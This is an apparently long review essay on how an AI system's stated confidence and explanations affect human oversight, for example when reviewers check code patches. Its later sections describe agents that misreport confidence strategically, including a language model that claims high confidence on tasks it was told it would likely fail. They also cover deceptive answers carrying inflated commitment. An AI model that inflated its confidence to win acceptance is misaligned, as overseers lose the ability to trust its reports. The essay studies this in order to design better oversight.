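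Regular feedback doesn't always stop an AI system's stated confidence from making people less accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every image, but the worst classifier's confidence still lowered their accuracy overall.

*Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on this kind of learning. Doula and colleagues (2026) argue that an uncertainty display shapes the habits people form over many decisions, as well as labelling a single output. They use game theory, the study of how people choose when outcomes depend on each other's choices. In each round, the assistant gives a recommendation with an uncertainty signal, and the user either accepts the recommendation or gives something up to verify it. According to the summary of the framework in *The Confidence Game*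 (2026), the signal's influence depends on the feedback and payoffs that the interface attaches to it.

Ideally, users learn to respond differently to different levels of stated confidence, for example by accepting confident recommendations and verifying doubtful ones. Someone who accepts every recommendation gains nothing from the stated confidence, however accurate it is. How carefully reviewers use the same figures could vary between companies, depending on their incentives. Reviewers who are rewarded only for the number of patches they approve have little reason to act on a low figure. They have more reason to do so if they also learn which of those patches later failed and this counts in their assessment.

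In a pilot study with 180 people, the mechanism that Doula and colleagues designed increased verification and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong outputs. The result is encouraging, but the mechanism combines a signal with consequences for the user, and the consequences may have caused much of the effect. More verification is also not always better. A reviewer who checked all 100 patches would never accept a wrong one blindly, but the figures would save no time.

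## Experiments that compare confidence with explanations

Premise 6 is that rationales help overseers less than stated confidence does. A direct test would give some people an AI system's confidence and others its reasons, then compare the quality of their decisions. Few experiments do exactly this. Other experiments add explanations to answers that already come with a confidence figure, which shows whether the explanations help but not which is more useful alone.

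### Following the AI on the right cases

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports two experiments on confidence and explanations. In the first, 72 people used records from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and how often people who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw what the AI system offered, and then chose either their own prediction or the system's as their final answer. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

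Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate. They also drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants saw plenty of cases with low confidence.

Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence followed the AI about equally often however sure it was. Those who saw its confidence followed the AI much more often when it was over 80% sure, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction.

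Yet their final answers were no more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues think the confidence figures didn't help because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. When the AI was sure, participants usually agreed with it already, so they gained little by following it more. When it was unsure, their own predictions were no better. For example, if the AI is right on 55% of its doubtful cases and a person on 52%, a person who always overrides it on those cases will be three percentage points less accurate on them.

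The researchers had tried to give half of the participants an advantage by withholding the most informative fact, marital status, from the AI. But the AI without this fact was almost as accurate as the full version (83% compared with 84% on ordinary cases), and participants who had the extra fact did not benefit significantly.

A code reviewer who sees a low confidence figure can read the code or run a test, whereas these participants could only replace the AI's prediction with their own. In the earlier example, sorted reports cut the total cost from 100 to 55 because every check revealed the truth. The income experiment shows that people respond sensibly to accurate confidence, but not how much they would gain by using it to decide what to check.

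### Explanations in place of confidence

The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction towards a higher or lower income. Participants don't seem to have used the chart to judge the AI's certainty, although bars that nearly cancel out indicate that the AI is unsure. They followed the AI about as often when it was unsure as when it was sure, much like people who had seen only its prediction. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw confidence, the chart or neither, though it was, if anything, lower with the chart.

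Only nine people saw the chart. Zhang and colleagues recruited them separately and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, instead of assigning everyone to groups at random. The larger first experiment also found that people respond to confidence, so that finding is fairly secure. The finding that explanations had no effect is much weaker, since a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed among nine people. A bar chart is also very different from a paragraph a coding agent writes about its patch.

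*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested written explanations. In the first of its three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had mattered.

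Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence in their own answers, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The last increase was small but statistically significant. Even a small increase could be harmful, because overseers who become more confident without becoming more accurate have less reason to check further.

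The second experiment directly compared explanations with probabilities. Each of 100 students, split into five groups, attempted ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students without AI help got 24.6% right, while the four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer scored highest, but the differences among the four groups with help were not significant.

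When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations. That difference would matter for oversight, but with 20 people in each group, the overall comparison of error recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The probabilities also came from a specialised puzzle-solving program and the explanations from Claude, so the two groups saw different systems as well as different kinds of report.

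### Adding explanations to confidence

A company can provide both confidence and explanations. *Why not both?* (2025) reports that, in earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, people and an AI system with about equal accuracy were more accurate together than either was alone when the people saw the system's answer and confidence. Adding explanations didn't improve their joint accuracy further.

*Why not both?* reports a similar experiment, based on the census task but with the income threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. The number of participants is 120 in the abstract and 112 in the methods section. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second also saw its confidence. A third saw the prediction, the confidence and the share of people in each income class whom the AI classified correctly. The fourth saw all of this plus charts showing which facts had influenced the AI in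 that case and in general.

The three groups that saw confidence ended up significantly more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, while the group that saw only predictions did not. The paper concludes that confidence was sufficient to improve accuracy. The evidence is mixed, because the prediction-only group also improved significantly on its unaided answers. The third and fourth groups did not improve significantly, partly because their unaided answers were already more accurate than those of the other groups. In three of the four groups, participants improved significantly when they were unsure and the AI was confident.

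Explanations did help people understand the model. Of the people who had seen explanations, 64.3% correctly identified which fact had mattered most in a particular prediction, and none of the other participants did. The group with explanations was also better at predicting the model's output and at choosing a change that would reverse it. But they were no better at recognising when the model was wrong, though only two questions tested this. Some of their advantage may come from how they were selected, because this group had to pass a short quiz about the charts before taking part.

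The additional information may also have distracted people from the confidence figure. Participants who saw only the prediction and the confidence figure said they relied on the AI about 19% more when it was confident. In the two groups that saw more information, reported reliance hardly changed with the AI's confidence. Explanations can't be the only cause, because one of those groups wasn't shown any.

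### Reasons that people can check

The third experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* favours explanations. The researchers gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. As before, they chose the questions so that the AI was right on six. The "errors corrected" column shows how often students found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

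| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities for each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so they weren't simply trusting the AI more. The difference in errors corrected is less certain than the difference in accuracy, because the paper reports identical statistical test results for the two, and one may be a copying mistake.

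In the experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities offered little warning. This may be partly because of how the questions were chosen. As with *Humanity's Last Exam*, selecting questions that a model got wrong can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. This selection affects explanations less, because a reader can check each step against the question.

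That difference may also explain why written explanations helped with the law school questions and not with the visual puzzles. The law school questions and their explanations were both in words, and a student could look for the point where the argument failed. For the puzzles, students had to translate a paragraph back into shapes and positions. The income charts offered even less to check, since participants could not easily tell whether the AI was right to give someone's age so much weight. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the AI models and the quality of their explanations, so they can't establish the cause.

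A study of competitive trivia found a similar advantage for reasons tied to the question. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players in nine teams played 24 matches with help from 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and then decided what to submit. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents would have given 77.6%.

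One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team said nitrogen. One agent said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other said nitrogen with 87%. The first agent had reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. Someone who followed the higher figure would have chosen the wrong answer, but reading the reasons could have led them to average the atomic numbers, 5 and 9, and find the mistake.

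Across the matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The agents' confidence barely predicted whether teams switched, and it was almost useless for telling who was right when a team and the agents disagreed. This may be partly because different people had built the agents, so 93% confidence from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. A company could correct for this by keeping a record for each agent.

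The study does not show that the explanations caused the better decisions, because Gor and colleagues observed the matches instead of varying the explanations at random. They acknowledge that agents may explain themselves better on easier questions. Some of the evidence on confidence also comes from few cases. An annotator watched recordings to see how teams chose among conflicting answers. In 307 revised answers, the team had not simply adopted an answer that both agents shared. Players relied on their own knowledge for about three quarters of these. They relied on an explanation in about 30 cases, and 83.3% of those answers were right. They relied on confidence in about 11 cases, and 54.5% of those answers, or about six, were right.

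The trivia players also tended to trust explanations for the wrong reasons. The explanations they chose were more likely to contain quotations and wording similar to the question. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, as judged by a language model, were better predictors of whether an answer was right. Specific evidence was among the best predictors of both the players' choices and correct answers. A quotation can therefore help a reader check an answer, but it can also lead the reader to trust a wrong one.

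### Explaining uncertainty beside the evidence

Another option is to explain the confidence figure itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people. Each person judged eight factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents containing evidence. One group received nothing more. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that supported or conflicted with the claim.

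Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which is close to an overseer's choice between accepting an output and checking it. When the verdict was wrong, they used it 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Those given an explanation of the uncertainty also used slightly fewer correct verdicts than the other groups. No difference between groups was statistically significant.

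The study's design made it hard to detect any benefit from the uncertainty explanations. Warren and colleagues deliberately balanced the claims so that the AI was right on some and wrong on others at both high and low certainty, which meant the percentage did not indicate whether a verdict was correct. Participants still used more of the high-certainty verdicts (62.6%) than the low-certainty ones (46.5%), much as people followed misleading confidence labels in the study by Fregosi and colleagues. A fair test of uncertainty explanations would need percentages that help predict whether a verdict is correct.

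The documents mattered more to participants than anything the AI wrote: they said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the certainty figure in 31.0%. Among people who received no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The explanations thus seem to have replaced some of the reading, without a significant rise in the use of wrong verdicts. This is more reassuring than the result of the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, where a diagram of arguments reduced checking but saved no time.

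Easy access may explain why so many people read the evidence. The documents opened next to the verdict with a click, and only three participants never opened one. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies that gave links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people followed them. For a code reviewer, the equivalent would be a reason with a link that opens the relevant function or test result beside the patch.

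### Long explanations and cautious wording

The length and tone of an explanation can also affect people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Participants saw the answer and the model's explanation, but no figure for the model's confidence. Each person took part in one of two experiments.

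The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence therefore carried information about their errors that the explanations did not convey.

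In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and varied the length of the explanations. For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. A third version was a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in the single sentence. But the longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. Both figures were bound to be low because the researchers had assigned the tone without regard to whether the model was likely to be right, though the extra hundred words in the long explanations could still have helped people spot errors.

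The models could produce reasons for whatever degree of confidence the researchers requested. When asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. It explained that the carts would move together at the same final velocity when told to sound sure, but when told to sound unsure, it suggested that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who trusted that reason could have rejected a right answer. The single sentence would have expressed the same doubt without the false reason.

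Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They used only the existing responses in which the two happened to match, and did not run a new experiment. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and they better separated right answers from wrong ones. The wording would have to follow an internal signal like this one, because wording not tied to such a signal might sound sure regardless of the model's internal confidence.

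Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When participants rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better answer to replace it. They might have done better if they could have looked the answer up.

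### Pooled results

Experiments have used different tasks, AI systems and types of explanation, so a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically, can show whether any overall advantage remains. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks, in which people choose among set options. To compare results across tasks, Haag divided each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varied between participants.

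In a comparison covering about 4,589 participants, people who received AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no help. That difference reflects both the predictions and the explanations, but most of it seems to come from the predictions. In a second comparison, covering 7,706 participants, people who received predictions with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received AI help without explanations. If one standard deviation is ten percentage points of accuracy, this second difference is less than one percentage point.

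Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for instance from poor random assignment, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. However, Haag covered explanations that highlight influential features, give similar examples or show what would change the result, which differ from a language model's argument for its answer. In some studies, the help without explanations also included a confidence score, so the 0.09 partly measures what explanations add to confidence and does not compare the two as alternatives.

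A small average effect can also result from large effects in opposite directions. In a study by Lai and Tan that Zhang and colleagues discuss, an AI system detected deception with 87% accuracy and unaided people with 51%. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether or not they were correct. This raised people's accuracy because the AI was usually right, but it would lower the accuracy of someone who was better than the AI. A higher score therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped people catch the AI's errors.

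*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) set a higher standard by testing whether people and AI together did better than whichever was better alone. The meta-analysis covered 74 studies and 370 effect sizes (measured differences in performance), according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the data. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding explanations accounted for when the combination succeeded.

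Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Studies typically lasted one session and offered no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of the 74 studies. When they received explanations without this feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they received both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range for that figure included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

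This suggests that people learn to use explanations by finding out which ones led to right answers. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, so something else about those conditions may explain their results. Berger and colleagues also expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable, as it often is in code review.

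## Why a model might misreport its confidence

People act on stated confidence even when it is a poor guide, so anyone who wants an answer accepted has a reason to overstate their confidence in it. If reviewers follow the 80% rule, an agent that gains from acceptance also gains from writing 80% on a patch it rates at 60%. This is the worry behind premise 5, and it would remain even if the agent knew its chances perfectly. Economists have long studied the same problem in human advisers, who often know more than the people they advise but have slightly different goals.

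### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Economists call such messages cheap talk if sending them carries no direct penalty and the receiver can't verify them. Crawford and Sobel found that when the two sides' interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

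Suppose a patch needs between 0 and 60 minutes of checking, with every length equally likely, and only the agent knows how long it needs. The reviewer wants to spend exactly that long, but the agent wants the reviewer to spend six minutes less. If the reviewer believed exact figures, the agent would report six minutes less than the true time. A reviewer who knew this would add the six minutes back, the agent would then subtract twelve, and the reviewer would soon learn nothing from the exact figures.

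The agent can still report truthfully if it uses less precise words. Suppose it says "short" for patches that need less than 42 minutes of review and "long" for the rest. The reviewer then spends the average time for the reported range, which is 21 or 51 minutes. For a patch that needs exactly 42 minutes, the agent would like the reviewer to spend 36. Both 21 and 51 are 15 minutes away from 36, so the agent has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "short" for any patch that needs less than 42 minutes and "long" for any that needs more, so it uses both words truthfully. A third word would work only if the disagreement were under five minutes instead of six. If the disagreement were 15 minutes or more, even two words would fail, and the reviewer might as well spend 30 minutes on every patch.

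According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if it wants the same thing as the receiver, but if their interests are directly opposed, neither side does better than it would with uninformative messages. An agent that only wants its patches accepted is close to the second case, although it and the reviewer want the same thing whenever a patch is good. If one report led to acceptance more often than the others, the agent would attach it to every patch, and the report would no longer distinguish good patches from bad.

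Real agents may care about more than acceptance, and inflated reports could lower their score for accuracy or lose them the user's trust.

### A forecaster with a stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. A strictly proper scoring rule would normally make an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice, but here the forecaster also gains from predicting rain.

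The Brier score shows how large such a stake has to be. An agent that believes a patch has probability p of being right, but reports q, adds (q − p)² to its expected penalty. Suppose it also receives a bonus b whenever its report reaches the acceptance threshold t. If p is below t, the cheapest report that earns the bonus is t itself, so

gain from misreporting = b − (t − p)²

An agent scored by the Brier penalty gains by overstating its confidence when the bonus b for reaching the threshold t exceeds (t − p)², where p is the patch's chance of being right. For a patch with a 60% chance and a threshold of 80%, the bonus must exceed (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04, which is 4% of the range between the best and worst possible Brier scores. The bonus must exceed only 0.0025 for a patch at 75%, but 0.25 for a patch at 30%. Small bonuses therefore distort the reports just below the threshold first.

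Those distortions are also the least harmful. With the earlier costs of 1 unit for a check and 5 for a missed fault, accepting a patch that has a 78% chance of being right costs 1.1 units on average, only 0.1 more than checking it. Accepting a patch that has a 60% chance of being right costs 2 units on average.

Boutilier's remedy is to adjust the forecaster's score so that the score and the private interest together reward honesty. In the patch example, the developer could subtract b from the agent's score each time a reviewer accepts a patch, which cancels the bonus, but the developer has to know b to do this. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who knows the forecaster's interests only roughly generally cannot guarantee honest reports, but can limit how far the reports stray from honesty and how much the resulting decisions suffer.

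Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, propose leaving the conflict in place and raising the bar. For the Brier score, the new bar is

t + √b

With a bonus of 0.01, a reviewer who wants to accept every patch with at least an 80% chance of being right should accept only reports of 90% or more. An agent whose patch has an 80% chance can claim 90% without a net loss, because the exaggeration lowers its score by 0.01, the same as the bonus. An agent with a worse patch would lose more than it gained by claiming 90%, so it reports honestly and the reviewer checks the patch. The reviewer therefore accepts the patches they wanted, without needing to know how many of the agent's patches are good.

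The figures are no longer calibrated, because every patch with a true chance between 80% and 90% is now labeled 90%. This reviewer is no worse off. But a colleague who works on a more sensitive product and needs at least 85% can't tell which of those patches qualify, and recalibration can't separate them again.

The method also works only up to a certain bonus size. When the threshold is 80%, the limit is 0.04, because reports can't go above 100%. If the bonus were 0.09, an agent that was 70% confident in its patch could claim certainty without a net loss. Giving the accuracy score more weight in training would help, since only the size of the bonus relative to the score matters. A logarithmic score would remove the limit, because its penalty for false certainty is unbounded. But Damani and colleagues showed that, for the same reason, it can reward a model for giving answers it rates as certain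 to be wrong.

Avoiding a sharp threshold also keeps the figures usable. Suppose the reviewer accepts patches at random, with a probability equal to the stated confidence. A bonus of 0.04 then raises every report by the same two points, which anyone can subtract. But the reviewer would accept roughly 60% of the patches that have a 60% chance of being right, when they should check them all. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, as long as the bonus is small enough for some threshold to work, an acceptance probability that rises in a straight line with the report is never the overseer's best rule. Overseers who use the reports well therefore create the incentive to misreport.

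Incomplete feedback can produce the same incentive without any bonus. Suppose reviewers find every fault in the patches they check, but only half of the faults in patches they accept without checking are ever found. A patch with a 60% chance of being right will then appear right 80% of the time if it is accepted unchecked. If the agent reports 80% and the reviewer accepts the patch, the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it honestly reports 60% and the reviewer checks the patch, the expected penalty is 0.24. Training that rewards accurate confidence, such as RLCR, therefore favours honesty only if the reward depends on whether the answer was right, not on whether anyone accepted it or noticed a fault.

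### The Confidence Game

Most people who use a commercial agent can't score it or fine it for exaggerating, but they can stop using it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti model this situation as a game with two players and two rounds.

In each round, the user has a task. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard, and therefore how likely the agent is to succeed. It then reports high or low confidence. The user either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it without help, which takes more effort but always works. The agent collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it gets easy tasks, and sees the agent's performance only after delegating.

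Suppose a user values a completed task at 10 and avoiding the effort of doing it at 6, and an agent charges a fee of 2 per attempt. Doing the task alone gives the user 10 − 6 = 4. Delegating it to an agent with success probability p gives the user 10p − 2 on average, which is more than 4 when p is above 60%. If the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, a fully informed user would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

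Now suppose half of all agents are honest and the other half are strategic and always report high confidence. If 70% of tasks are easy, then out of every 100 tasks, agents report high confidence on the 70 easy ones and on 15 of the 30 hard ones. Tasks with a high report therefore succeed (70 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3) / 85, or about 79%, of the time. At that rate the user keeps delegating, so the strategic agents' bluff succeeds. The user gains an average of 1.65 per task compared with having no agent, but would have gained 2.10 if all agents were honest.

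If only 30 out of 100 tasks are easy, high reports cover those 30 and 35 hard ones, which implies a success rate of about 58%. The user then stops delegating, which eliminates the fees and the gain of 0.90 per task that honest agents would have offered. Honest agents lose business too, because the user can't tell them apart from the others. Even a strategic agent would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

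A strategic agent can't make its confidence reports credible by promising to be honest, because honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a pattern that neither side has a reason to abandon). In the last round, the agent has no future business to protect, so it claims high confidence whenever that would win the fee. It would also bluff in the first round if the user expected honesty. A failure after a high report would then look like bad luck, since even easy tasks fail one time in ten, and would not damage the agent's reputation.

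### How far reputation restrains inflation

Reputation does restrain some agents. Suppose the user is certain of the agent's ability and knows that 40% of tasks are easy. If strategic agents always bluff, a high report implies a 64% chance of success, just enough for the user to delegate. But if the agent then fails, the user's belief that it is honest falls from 50% to 8%, because strategic agents fail after high reports much more often than honest ones. Another high report from the same agent would then imply only a 55% chance of success, so the user would not delegate.

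If an agent with a hard task bluffs, it collects a fee of 2 now and has a 30% chance of succeeding and earning the next round's fee as well. If it admits that the task is hard, it gets nothing now but is sure of the next fee, because the user takes the admission as a sign of honesty. When both rounds count equally, bluffing brings 2.6 on average and honesty brings 2, so the agent bluffs. If the future counts twice as much as the present, bluffing brings 3.2 and honesty brings 4, so the agent admits that the task is hard.

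Even this patient agent won't be entirely honest, because if it were, the user would go back to treating failures as bad luck. In the game's equilibrium, the agent bluffs just often enough that a single failure leaves the user undecided. With these numbers, it bluffs on about one hard task in ten.

The restraint disappears when the agent is good enough. If 70% of tasks are easy, an agent that always claims high confidence still succeeds 72% of the time. The user would keep delegating to it even after concluding that it was strategic, so it has no reason to admit low confidence. More generally, Arghal and colleagues find that the more the user trusts an agent's honesty and ability, the more failures the agent can have before losing that trust, which leads to more bluffing in the equilibria they compare. An overseer who relies on reputation should therefore expect it to protect least against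 bluffing by agents with the best records.

Agents in the game can also understate their confidence, because a user who declines to delegate never learns how the agent would have done. But equilibria with understatement arise only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, and they always involve some overstatement.

### A language model in the agent's place

To see whether a language model would behave this way, Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it its chance of success, which was either 85% or 15%, so any false report would be a choice rather than a poor estimate. The prompt also gave the payoffs, which again made delegation worthwhile above a 60% chance of success. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current round, and collected about 4,000 reports.

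The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on the easy tasks, reporting high confidence on 98.3% of them. In 75 of the 100 situations, it inflated its confidence on at least half of the hard tasks.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In situations where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. Where the user would always have delegated after a high report, the model's stated expectations implied a 68% chance of delegation. A model that understood its user better might therefore inflate its confidence more, though the experiment didn't test this.

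The rate also depended on the prompt. The 56% figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing, which required the model to write down the payoffs it expected from each report before choosing one. With other prompts that explained the user's aims or the agent's private information, the model bluffed on up to 86% of hard tasks.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit that honest agents would have provided. Even if the user knew exactly how often strategic agents bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, because the agents would often give the same report for easy and hard tasks. As with the flat reports in the patch example, recalibration could not recover the missing information. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, but the experiment did not measure whether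 they do.

A second experiment used real mathematics questions, so the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered each question once in the ordinary way and once as the agent in the game, stating its confidence as a number each time. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers from 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
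| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers marked 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but little more than a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. They tried three changes to the prompt, including a shorter version and one with a higher limit on output length, but accuracy still fell. The doubling therefore overstates how much the incentive raised stated confidence.

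The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers fell by half, which is better evidence of distortion. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%. A reviewer who accepted every answer marked 90% or more would have let through 26 wrong answers in every 100, instead of 13.

These experiments show that a model may exaggerate its confidence when its instructions make that profitable. The prompt described the model as a strategic agent whose report need not match its true chance of success. The mathematics experiment only described a user, and in the other, the user was a formula that updated its beliefs perfectly. Both experiments used a single model, which newer ones have since overtaken. A vendor that charges for each task could put similar instructions in a prompt that customers never see. However, the results don't show that agents inflate their confidence when nobody has given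 them a reason to.

### Incentives from ordinary training

Training could lead a model to misreport its confidence without anyone intending it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper argues that most training and evaluation rewards guessing in this way. This explains why a model would answer when it should decline, but not why it would report high confidence in a guess, since such grading ignores stated confidence.

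Human feedback more directly affects how sure a model sounds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model often scores answers by predicting which ones human raters would prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one such model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human raters similarly disliked expressions of doubt, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty. Training on these scores would teach a model to leave out "I'm not sure" more than to add "I'm certain".

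The effect on numerical confidence is less clear. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after training on human preferences and found that the trained versions mostly stated confidence at the top of the scale. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites an earlier finding that numerical confidence became better calibrated after such training, while token probabilities became worse calibrated. Raters may rarely see percentages in the answers they compare, so their dislike of hedging may affect a model's words more than its numbers.

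Models also favour their own answers when nobody offers them a reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, where the figures should total 100%. When the researchers presented the option as the user's answer, the total averaged between about 135% and 243%, depending on how they measured confidence. When they presented it as the model's own, the total averaged between 198% and 315%. Training could have rewarded this habit, but the experiment doesn't show where it comes from.

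A model with such habits is not strategic in the sense used here, because it doesn't choose its report to influence a particular decision. Recalibration can correct a habit, but if a model reports whatever figure will win acceptance, its reports will change when the company changes the threshold, and the old record will no longer apply.

Rewarding an agent for merged patches could produce that second kind of behaviour if reviewers see its stated confidence. This could happen even if the model never reasons about the reviewers. The bonus b in the formula would then be a large part of the reward. Developers can avoid this by hiding the confidence figure from whoever grants the reward, or by rewarding only what later proves right.

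What a model is asked to rate may also affect the pressure to inflate its rating. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to give each answer two separate ratings. One was for belief, or how likely the answer was to be true, and the other was for commitment, or how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged. When the models gave deceptive answers, they often rated their commitment well above their belief. In one set of ethical dilemmas, instructing Qwen3-32B to answer falsely lowered its average belief rating by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

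When people compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Asad and colleagues also trained a model to prefer unethical options, using nearly 22,000 examples that contained no confidence ratings and no instructions to deceive. Such training could raise the model's commitment to deceptive answers without a matching rise in belief. An overseer should therefore ask how likely an answer is to be right, rather than the vaguer question of how confident the model feels.

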